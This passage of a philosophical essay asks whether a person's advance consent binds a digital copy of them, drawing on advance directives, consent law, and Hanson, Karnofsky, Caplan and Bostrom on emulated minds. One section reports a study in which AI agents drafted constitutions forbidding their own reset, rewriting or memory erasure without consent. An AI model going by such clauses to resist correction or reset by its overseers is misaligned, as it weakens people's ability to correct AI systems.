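Feinberg still sees good reasons for courts not to enforce a slavery contract. Enforcement would mean hunting down runaways, bringing them back in irons and prosecuting anyone who had hidden them. These reasons are weaker for copies. A copy has nowhere to run, and Durham's original enforced his wishes with a small software change, which the public did not have to watch. A more important effect of non-enforcement would be that a master who locks up or beats his slave has no valid contract to use as a defence against a charge of false imprisonment or assault. If the law protected copies as it protects other people, a court that refused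 to recognise the woman's form would leave the company exposed to the same charges.

Feinberg also considers cases where someone's earlier and later wishes conflict. If you ask a friend to wake you at five and ignore your protests, the friend should ignore them, because you were thinking clearly when you asked and will be half asleep when you protest. If you made a request in a rage and are now calm, the friend should follow your later wish. When you were equally clear-headed both times, Feinberg sides with the earlier self if it expressly gave up the right to change its mind. He thinks people would have much less control over their lives if they couldn't bind themselves in this way. So he holds that the wife of Parfit's Russian nobleman is still bound by her promise not to let him take back his land, although she might be right to break it out of pity if keeping it would make him permanently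 miserable.

Feinberg's argument is probably the best one available to the company, but the company would struggle to meet his conditions. The woman's form says how long the company may use the copy, but not that she gives up the right to change her mind, as Feinberg would require. He also insists that the earlier and later selves are one person. If they were two, he says, we couldn't explain how one could bind the other without the other's consent. He adds that nobody can give up what was never theirs. A slave whose master orders him to kill someone can't plead that he had signed away his duty not to kill, because he owed that duty to the victim. So Feinberg's argument helps the company only if the woman and the copy are the same person, and even then someone might rightly release the copy out of pity.

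### Breaking a promise and withdrawing consent

The company may be confident partly because it treats the form as a promise. A promise gives someone a new claim against you, whereas consent only waives one of yours. Suppose a woman agrees to sit for a portrait for ten days and walks out after three. She has broken a promise, and she may have to return her fee and pay the cost of finding another sitter. But the painter can't lock the studio door, because he was allowed to keep her in the chair only while she was willing to be there.

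Courts usually treat employment in much the same way. They may order a worker who leaves before the contract ends to pay damages, but they rarely order anyone to go on working. Mill too recognises that people who encourage others to rely on them take on new obligations, and that they do wrong if they back out without weighing those obligations. But he denies that they must carry out the agreement "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party".

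The company may therefore have a legitimate complaint on Friday. It paid for a scan and paid a fee, but it has no worker. The obvious remedy is for the woman at home to return the money. If the copy also counts as a signer, it may share the debt, but it has no bank account to pay from. Making it work off the debt would be debt bondage, which international law groups with slavery.

Withdrawing consent also has limits. The copy can't withdraw its consent to the scan, because the scan is over. If a patient changes her mind halfway through an operation under local anaesthetic, the surgeon has to close the wound before stopping. The company might similarly need a few days to find the copy somewhere else to live, if the only alternative were to delete it, but it could stop giving the copy filing to do in the meantime.

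Someone could also promise never to withdraw consent. Breaking that promise might be wrong, but it would still end the consent, unless people can also give up the power to withdraw it. A few medical procedures seem to let people give up that power.

### Margo

The best-known example of using earlier consent to bind a later self is the advance directive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the rules for following a patient's earlier wishes were designed for conditions such as a persistent vegetative state. An unconscious patient has no new wishes that could conflict with the old ones, but a patient with dementia may have many.

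In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who got to know her, thought her "one of the happiest people I have known" (recounted in Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had signed a directive years earlier, refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia. If she now needs treatment to stay alive, her doctors have to choose between following the directive and treating a contented woman who has forgotten it.

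Dworkin thinks Margo's directive should be followed. He distinguishes *experiential* interests, in how life feels, from *critical* interests, in having what you value come about. An adult has no reason to satisfy her childhood wish to play with dolls if she would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia is like the sailor's wish. She can no longer understand it, but Dworkin thinks it is still hers and more important than her present pleasures. She also can't replace it, because she has lost the ability to act from conviction or a sense of who she is.

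The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had already raised two objections to this kind of view in 1986. The first is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so doctors should do what is best for the patient as she is now, and Margo is enjoying her life. Dworkin's boat example answers this objection, but in that example the sailor is dead and nobody has to suffer to honor his wishes. Dresser's second objection is that if a person lasts only as long as their psychological continuity, severe dementia may replace the patient with a new person, and the woman who signed has no authority to decide whether that person lives.

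Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accept that dementia might end one individual's existence and begin another's. They think the earlier individual could still decide what happens to her successor, because she has something like a property right over what is left of her, much as she does over her corpse. But they limit this to successors who are not persons. They agree that if the successor is a person, letting someone else run her affairs would violate her rights.

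Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, tries to defend directives against the identity objection by treating them as contracts between patients and doctors. A life insurance policy pays out when the person who bought it no longer exists. In Dowie's view, a directive can likewise bind doctors after psychological continuity has gone, because the patient keeps her social and legal identity, which depends partly on her persisting body. The company can't easily use this argument to avoid the question of who the copy is, because on Friday the woman at home has the body, the name and the relatives. Lumon could use it more easily, since Helly has Helena's body, but it would have to explain what the contract does for the patient, because the contracts Dowie defends are for the patient's own care.

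The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dworkin and Dresser. She points out that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and knowing how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease often destroys the second before the first. A patient may still care about her family, or about helping people, but be too confused to act on these values. Jaworska thinks that this patient's present values should guide her treatment, and that whoever decides for her should help her act on them. The earlier self's wishes apply only once the patient can no longer value anything. On this view, Margo's treatment should depend on whether she still cares about something or only enjoys things. Seana Shiffrin protects the later self more, because she thinks that even the ability to make choices and control one's own experience deserves respect.

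Whichever of them is right, the copy's own wishes count on Friday. It has values, can explain them, and would act on them if the company let it. Dworkin gives the earlier self more authority than the others do, but only after the later self has lost the capacity for autonomy. Neither the copy nor Helly has lost that capacity, and Helena refuses Helly's resignation without suggesting that Helly is confused.

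### When a patient with dementia resists

Dutch law allows a doctor to end the life of a patient who has asked for it and whose suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express their will, a written request can replace a spoken one. In 2016 a nursing home doctor relied on such a request from a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia. In a later version she wrote that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. In the home she often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it wasn't time yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman started to get up while the doctor was giving the fatal drugs, and her family held her down while the doctor finished.

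Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a court in The Hague cleared her in September 2019. It found that the patient had no longer understood what euthanasia was, so the doctor didn't have to ask her again. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court agreed that doctors may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia, as long as they meet the law's other conditions, including the one about suffering. It added that a doctor can't rely on the request if the patient's words or behaviour show that her situation isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote it.

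Quebec has allowed advance requests for assisted dying since 30 October 2024, for people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's that will take away their ability to consent. While they are still capable, they work with a professional to describe the symptoms that should lead to their assisted death. Quebec gives more weight than the Dutch courts did to what the patient does at the end. A patient who is no longer competent to consent may still be able to refuse, and staff must respect her refusal unless they find that her resistance is only a symptom of the illness, like the resistance some patients show to being washed.

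These are the most drastic powers any legal system gives an earlier self, and they don't apply to a patient who understands what is about to happen and objects. If the woman in the Dutch nursing home had said that she remembered her request and had changed her mind, the doctor would have had no defence.

### Asking others to ignore you

A self-binding directive comes closer to what the company needs, because its author expects to object. People with bipolar disorder may want doctors to treat them during a manic episode even though they will probably refuse. The usual comparison is with Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he could hear the Sirens. The Netherlands has given such directives legal force in psychiatry since 2008.

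In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, 565 people with bipolar disorder answered an open question about self-binding directives. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, 37 (7%) were ambivalent and 65 (12%) were against. Among those in favour, 411 gave as their main reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Opponents cited practical problems and human rights, and some thought their wishes during an episode were valid too. The respondents chose to take part, and most were judging a proposal rather than remembering being overruled.

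Durham's letter reads like a self-binding directive. He predicted the panic, considered it temporary, and arranged for nobody to act on it. The woman at the clinic could do the same by asking the company to ignore anything her copy said in its first hour.

But someone with bipolar disorder usually knows from experience what an episode is like. After she recovers, she can compare her judgement then with her judgement during the episode, and thank her doctors or revoke the directive. The woman has no experience of being a copy, and her copy will never return to her old life and reconsider the decision from there. Durham had better evidence than she does, because four earlier copies had all told him to stop, but he decided that they had lost their nerve.

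A panicking copy might still be like a patient in a manic episode for a while, which could justify a short delay before anyone acts on an irreversible request to end its run. It is harder to see how panic could justify making the copy do the filing, since doctors who detain a manic patient don't make her work.

### A clear-headed copy working for someone else

In all these cases the later self has lost the ability to decide, at least for a time, and the earlier self is trying to protect the same person. Margo's imagined directive was meant to spare her a life she would have hated, and Odysseus wanted to avoid shipwreck. But the copy has lost none of the woman's abilities, and the company wants the copy's labour. No hospital could act on a directive that said, "If I develop dementia, hire me out as a cleaner and ignore my complaints," even if its author had been fully competent and had badly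 wanted the wages for her children.

Some countries let people agree in advance to take part in dementia research that won't benefit them. This is closer to the company's plan, because the benefit goes to others. But researchers normally have to stop if the participant objects, so the later self can withdraw the permission the earlier self gave.

Soldiers are a more awkward example. A volunteer who enlists for four years can't simply resign after four months, however clear-headed he is, and the army may imprison him for leaving. His service is also mainly for other people. If people can bind themselves to military service, it isn't obvious why they can't bind themselves to clerical work, which is much safer.

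However, a soldier's term has an end date, and he can apply to leave early, for example as a conscientious objector. Even with these limits, many people think the compulsion is acceptable only because a country may need an army to survive. A company following this model would have to give each copy a fixed term and let someone outside the company hear the copy's appeals. It would also need a purpose comparable to national defence, which rules out uses such as answering customers' letters.

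### Consent that has to continue

Canadian law on sexual consent follows the opposite rule, and gives an earlier agreement no force once the person can't change their mind. In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), a woman had agreed to let her partner choke her, and she lost consciousness. When she came round, he was performing a sexual act on her. The Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether she could have consented to that act in advance. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin held for the majority that consent requires "a conscious, operating mind throughout the sexual activity", and the court restored the man's conviction.

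The majority was mainly concerned with the right to stop. Xtra's *Supreme Court rules in advance-consent-to-sex case* quotes its reasoning that advance consent would in effect remove the woman's right to change her mind at any point, since an unconscious person can't use that right. Three judges dissented because they thought she had consented while conscious and had never revoked that consent, even in her own mind. ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* points out that both sides believed they were protecting her autonomy. Judges in Alberta had divided the same way over a similar case in 2006.

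The company would lose under either opinion. The majority required consent to last as long as the act does, and the copy's consent ended on Friday morning. The dissenters would have let an earlier agreement stand because the woman never withdrew it, but the copy withdrew its agreement aloud to an employee.

The ruling interprets one part of Canada's Criminal Code, and its rule would not work in hospitals. Patients under general anaesthetic can't change their minds either, yet surgeons operate on them because they consented beforehand. Need partly explains the difference. Most major surgery would be impossible if the patient had to stay awake, but sex can wait until both people are conscious, and clerical work can wait too.

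### Laws for beings that can fork

Legislators have had no reason to say whether consent survives copying, because nobody has yet copied a person. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked AI agents to write constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. The lawmakers and their subjects were both programs, which people can copy, merge and restore from backups. In each session, a single language model played six or seven characters, including an Idealist, a Libertarian and a Secretary, who debated and then voted. Over 40 sessions, models from six families produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total.

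Rules about consent to modification appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions. Many resemble human law. The Mistral model, for example, repeated the European Union's definition of consent to the use of personal data almost word for word. Others, such as clauses that require an agent's consent before anyone splits it, merges it with another agent, rewrites its values or returns it to an earlier state, have no close human equivalent. One clause prohibits forcibly resetting an agent or erasing its memories without its consent, except as an audited last resort. If this clause applied to copies, it would stop the company from restarting the woman's copy every hour to keep its connection with her from fading.

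Ricaud and Galushko note that human rules about consent assume that the person who agrees will still be there after the act. A forked or rewritten agent may not be the agent that agreed. They found no clause on whether consent given before a fork, a rewrite or a return to an earlier state still binds whoever exists afterwards. A model called Elephant came closest, with a right to undo changes while "preserving a verifiable chain of cognitive continuity", but that right assumes the very continuity that is in dispute.

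They conclude that the models extend familiar legal ideas to new situations without working out what those situations would change. The omission may be weaker evidence about the models than this suggests, because Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that their debate format may have left little room for detail, and human authors have left similar gaps. For instance, Danaher and Nyholm's principle for digital duplicates gives the original person, but not the duplicate, a right to withdraw.

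A rule requiring consent before a fork would not have helped Durham's copy. Durham agreed to all five scans, so he would have complied with the rule each time, and it would not have settled whether the fifth copy was entitled to a working lever.

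## Whether a willing copy settles the matter

If the copy on Friday hears the whole story and says it will do the filing, the company no longer needs to show who signed the form, because the mind that will do the work has agreed.

On this view, the original's consent matters mainly as a forecast of whether the copy will consent. If a friend asks you at dinner to wake her for an eclipse, you try, and if she groans and turns over, you let her sleep. The woman's consent form likewise gave the company a reason to start the copy and find out whether it was willing. Consent can be properly given and still be a poor forecast. In *Permutation City*, Durham's first four copies all ended their runs within minutes, so his enthusiasm was weak evidence that the fifth would want to continue.

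### Copies that last a working day

The economist Robin Hanson expects enormous numbers of willing copies. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he tries to predict an economy of *ems*, brain emulations that can run at different speeds and copy themselves. *Spurs* do most of the work. An em makes these copies at the start of a working day, and they end or retire by the end of it. Many spurs finish their task in a subjective hour.

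In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson compares an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen with a spur, a copy that works for eight hours and then ends. The spur needs only a third as much computing for each hour of work, but nobody learns anything from the hours it worked.

Hanson thinks spurs would accept ending because ems wouldn't see it as death. They would think of the spur as a part of themselves that they "choose not to remember". He also expects ems to trust other copies of the same human more than people now trust their families, and he thinks such a competitive economy would soon replace any em who couldn't stand the arrangement.

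Ending a copy after an hour's work is plausibly like forgetting that hour, since a sedated patient may lose about as much. The comparison is much less plausible for a copy that has been filing for fifty years and would lose most of its life. Even for an hour, the cases differ, because the patient who wakes up is a continuation of the one who winced, while the em who carries on inherits nothing from the spur. An em's memories also make spurs seem safer than they are, because it remembers only being the one who carried on, however many spurs it has made.

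Some spurs retire instead. Computational Complexity (2016), a computer science blog, describes the bargain as a working life of perhaps a few minutes in exchange for a long retirement at a slower speed. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retiree at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per calendar day as an em at human speed, but it experiences only about nine hours per calendar year. Hanson roughly extrapolates from earlier eras that the em era will last a year or two, so the long retirement might feel like less than a day unless it outlasted the era. He names low interest rates, revolutions and wars as the main threats to an indefinite retirement, and a spur should hear about these before it accepts.

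### Karnofsky's temporary copy

Hanson's ems are used to making spurs. *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, by the writer Holden Karnofsky (2021), describes someone making one for the first time. A digital person with a deadline at work asks a company for a temporary copy and only half listens to the explanation. The copy wakes up alone in a nice hotel room, joins a video call and sees itself on the screen. The original asks it to write the first half of a report.

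The copy is dismayed to learn that this will be its whole life. It protests that it wanted to make a copy to help with a report, and says, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The original admits that they should have thought of that, then looks through the company's notes for something encouraging to say. The original tells the copy that it will have dinner with its favourite people at its favourite restaurant, go to sleep, and carry on with its life tomorrow, missing only the memory of today.

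The copy thinks this might still be dying. The original compares it to an ordinary night's sleep. Perhaps a person stops existing whenever they fall asleep, and a new person with the same body and memories wakes up in the morning. The original argues that if that doesn't bother the copy, this shouldn't either. The original also points out that they both agreed to it.

When the copy asks what happens if it refuses the work, it learns that it would lose the dinner, spend the day in the hotel room, and still end when it goes to sleep that night. At this stage, refusing only gets it out of the work. Karnofsky imagines that some people would go ahead anyway.

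If the copy still refuses, the original turns to a second plan, which costs extra. The copy can retire to a slower community if they meet the deadline. It will find copies of most of the important people in its life there, though it may need a new job and some new friends. The copy says it doesn't want to move, and the original replies that the company had explained that this could happen. The copy admits it had pictured itself as the permanent one.

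Finally, the original offers full continuation, in which the copy can stay at normal speed, more or less as an identical twin. The two will have to sort out their jobs and relationships, and neither may ever make a temporary copy again, because they will have shown that they aren't suited to it.

A copy's agreement is much stronger evidence that it is willing if it can refuse the work and still live out its whole life. If the copy will end tonight whatever it says, its agreement to end tonight is very weak evidence. But if it could live on without writing a word of the report, and still chooses to write it and end, it probably means it. Offering retirement doesn't strengthen the evidence as much, because the copy has to earn it by working.

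The order of the offers is flawed because the copy hears about each option only after turning down the one before. An obliging copy would write its half of the report and end at bedtime without learning that it could have lived. The company should list all three options at the start of the call. The company also tells originals to describe ending as waking up as the original, which is the claim that the copy doubts.

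The ban on further temporary copies treats a copy's refusal as a sign that the original wrongly predicted what the copy would want. Because the ban also applies to the original, it gives people a reason to think carefully beforehand, though it also puts some pressure on the copy. Karnofsky expects that most people would imagine this conversation before deciding, and suggests that the company could require consultations. A good consultant would make the client rehearse the copy's side of the call. Greta, for instance, might have cancelled her order after ten minutes of imagining herself inside the egg.

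Full continuation would be hard to offer to many copies. An original who offers it to one copy risks having to share a job and a marriage with a twin. Someone who offered it to 80 copies would have to be ready for 80 twins, and would probably make fewer copies.

### Minds chosen for saying yes

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that employers would offer exits at all. He expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, with little human personality. He argues that most people wouldn't see ems as human, and that ems wouldn't count as human under the law. Humans would decide which brains to copy and the conditions the copies would wake up in, and could choose docile people.

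Caplan thinks the only self-interested reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know how much each one can do. Copying would remove that reason. An employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieved. The employer could then threaten all the copies with horrible pain if they did less. Caplan would be content with this, because he doubts that ems would be conscious. If they aren't conscious, a copy's willingness doesn't matter either.

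The two economists also disagree about how good an em's life would be. Hanson stresses that poor ems needn't be hungry, sick or in pain. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that parents whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would not be comforted to hear that almost everyone in history had been equally poor.

Hanson had answered an earlier version of the slavery claim in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. He argues that total control backed by pain suits simple jobs, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Complex jobs depend more on motivation and are easier to sabotage, so owners gave the slaves who did them some discretion and often some income. Most em jobs would be complex. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority. In the Roman Empire, they were about 10% of the population. Hanson also doubts that employers would prize docility, which psychologists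 associate with neuroticism as well as agreeableness. The first people scanned would be successful volunteers from a world that bans slavery and would not expect to become slaves.

In the io9 interview, he adds that slavery earns little profit when wages are close to subsistence. An owner gains only the difference between what a worker earns and what the worker costs to maintain, and for ems that difference would be small.

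These are good reasons to doubt that nearly all ems would be slaves. But Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. Acevedo's copies come close to doing this in "Lena". Coercion might also be cheaper than Hanson assumes. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests that someone could raise one em under constant punishment, copy it, and just pretend that the punishment would continue. The cost of the cruelty per copy would fall as the number of copies grew. Each copy would be too frightened to refuse, and would probably say that it was happy to help.

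In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers "voluntary slavery", which falls between Caplan's slaves and Hanson's free workers. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, digital minds might live much as slaves do without literally being slaves, and employers might select them for liking it. Copies would be so cheap that it would often be convenient to make one and switch it off later, which is in a sense killing a person.

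One reader in the group's discussion thinks it would be easy to find people who would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies. But their consent is almost no evidence that their copies would be willing. An egoist's copy is also an egoist, and it will care as little about the original's plans as the original cares about the copy's welfare.

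Another proposal in that discussion is to treat an original and all the copies as one legal unit with a single vote that governs itself as it likes. Even a dictatorship within the unit might be fair, because every member shares the past self who chose to dominate the others. On this view, a copy that complains of oppression by its original almost admits that it would have done the same. That may well be true, but the copy still has a complaint, just as a pickpocket does when someone steals his wallet. An objector raises the case of someone who arranges, before duplicating, for one successor to suffer so that the other can benefit. Such an arrangement would be unenforceable if the sufferer could appeal to a law against abuse. Anyone who thinks the copy's own agreement is decisive should welcome that result.

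Selecting a copy for its willingness doesn't make that willingness less real. Choir auditions select people who like singing, and nobody thinks they sing against their will. But the people who fail the audition go home. If a company starts the same scan in twenty slightly different rooms, deletes the nineteen copies that object and hires the twentieth, it has killed nineteen people to find a willing one, even though the twentieth may be sincere.

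A company could also change a copy's mood instead of searching for a cheerful one. Bostrom's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from the same chapter, argues that we shouldn't guess how emulations feel by imagining ourselves in their place. Their owners could set their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood was most productive. That might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on not making mistakes, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know which. In his bleakest picture, someone strains on a steep treadmill and won't get a break until they die in 49 years.

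If owners made their copies eager, the copies would always say yes. That agreement would prove little if a copy had refused before its owner adjusted it, just as a surgeon can't get valid consent by drugging a reluctant patient into a good mood. The case is harder to judge if a company makes the adjustment before first waking the copy, so that it never refuses and is happy. Its happiness surely counts for something. But its mind is no longer quite the original person's, so that person's consent is a worse guide to what the copy would want, and the company partly caused its contentment.

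Bostrom says in a note that even if every worker were always content, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds, though moral theories disagree about which. He would like someone to be able to intervene if things went badly, and perhaps an escape hatch into oblivion for minds whose lives had become permanently worse than nothing. That hatch would have suited Durham's first four copies, but it would not help a copy whose owner had removed its wish to use it. It also offers less than Karnofsky's last exit, which lets a copy stop working and go on living.

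### Cheerful and misinformed

Acevedo's copy wakes up in a good mood without anyone adjusting it. But its willingness doesn't count as consent by ordinary standards, because it doesn't know what it is agreeing to and the people asking are lying to it.

Some missing information is harmless, such as a patient not knowing that the syringe came from Scotland. One way to tell whether a fact matters is to ask whether learning it would change the person's answer. Users of Acevedo's scan lie to the copy because they know the truth would change its answer. Any of them could tell it the truth in a few sentences, whereas nobody in 2031 could have told Acevedo what would happen to his scan.

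Perhaps an original could agree in advance to the deception. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that ems will accept being placed now and then in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. People already agree to surprise fire drills, and an em who consented beforehand and learned the truth afterwards might have no complaint. But Hanson also expects that ems would suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happened, and would be especially loyal as a result. A copy that thinks any conversation about quitting may be a loyalty test will say it wants to keep working, so the company learns something from its answer only if the copy believes it can safely say no.

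Another of Hanson's devices might produce an honest forecast. Two ems who disagree could each put a spur into a sealed "safe", where one spur tells the other what it knows. The safe then returns a single bit, such as whether the second spur now agrees. A company could similarly tell a sealed copy the full truth about a job and let out only its yes or no. That would be far better evidence than the original's guess. But the copy would have to wake up, hear about the job and then end, and the company would have to decide beforehand, without asking the copy, whether that was acceptable.

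### How many copies the signer agreed to

Karnofsky's worker makes one copy, while Acevedo approved about 80 duplicates and ended up with millions of copies. The number can change whether it makes sense to sign. Suppose, using invented values, that the original gains 100 from the scan and each of *n* copies loses 1. The combined losses exceed the gain when *n* is greater than 100.

A signer who expects only to be the original will sign whatever *n* is, since the gain is always 100. Another signer gives equal weight to all *n* + 1 successors, meaning the original and every copy. For that signer, the average result is:

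(100 − *n*) / (*n* + 1)

The table gives some values for this illustration. The figures of 80 and 6.5 million come from "Lena".

| Copies (*n*) | Result for the original | Average over all successors | Total over all successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 49.5 | 99 |
| 80 | 100 | about 0.25 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6.5 million | 100 | almost −1 | −6,499,900 |

With 80 copies, the second signer would just about agree. With 6.5 million copies, the original's 100 hardly affects the average, and agreeing is about as bad as being certain to become a copy.

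On Monday, though, a signer usually can't know *n*, because it depends on what the company does later, whether anyone steals the file, and perhaps how courts rule decades afterwards. Nobody can give informed consent without knowing *n* when *n* determines whether the bargain is good or terrible. A signer could set a limit, such as 80 copies, without knowing the exact number. But a limit only protects the signer if it is enforced, and Acevedo's permissions worked as a limit until American courts decided that he had no right to control the scan.

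A small risk of losing control may be enough to rule out signing, depending on whether the signer considers the copies' average or total welfare. Suppose there will be 80 copies, or 6.5 million if the file leaks. A signer who weighs the average welfare in each outcome by its probability would sign if the chance of a leak was below about one in five. A signer who uses total welfare instead would refuse if the chance was above about one in 325,000. Averaging treats a leak to millions of copies as hardly worse than a leak to thousands, which is hard to accept if each extra copy is another mind having a bad time.

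A more basic dispute is whether to average at all. In the row for 80 copies, the average is positive although 80 of the 81 successors lose. A defender could compare the scan to a lottery ticket that costs 1 and gives a 1 in 81 chance of gaining 100. Plenty of people would buy that ticket, and the losers could hardly complain. This comparison assumes that the signer has a chance of turning out to be any one of the successors, as in Catherine's coin toss in *SOMA*. If the signer instead simply has 81 successors, one with the money and 80 with the work, then nobody took a gamble and lost.

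People accept a bad week at work for the sake of a holiday because the same person has both. After the scan, the copies will never enjoy the original's 100, even if they were the original on Monday. Critics of utilitarianism have long made a similar objection to adding up gains and losses across different people, since a benefit to one doesn't compensate another. Someone who thinks the copies are strangers will apply that objection here, while someone who accepts Lewis's account has more reason to average, because all the successors shared the decision and none could favour themselves. But they might still have agreed on terms that left nobody badly off, rather than terms with the highest average.

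The original could settle part of the dispute by paying the copies. With 80 copies, the original could give each copy 1, keep 20, and leave nobody worse off. With more than 100, the original would run out of money before paying them all. Payment also works only if it can make up for what the copies lose, and if someone lets them spend it. Karnofsky's slow retirement is a payment of this kind, since it gives the copy something it can use.
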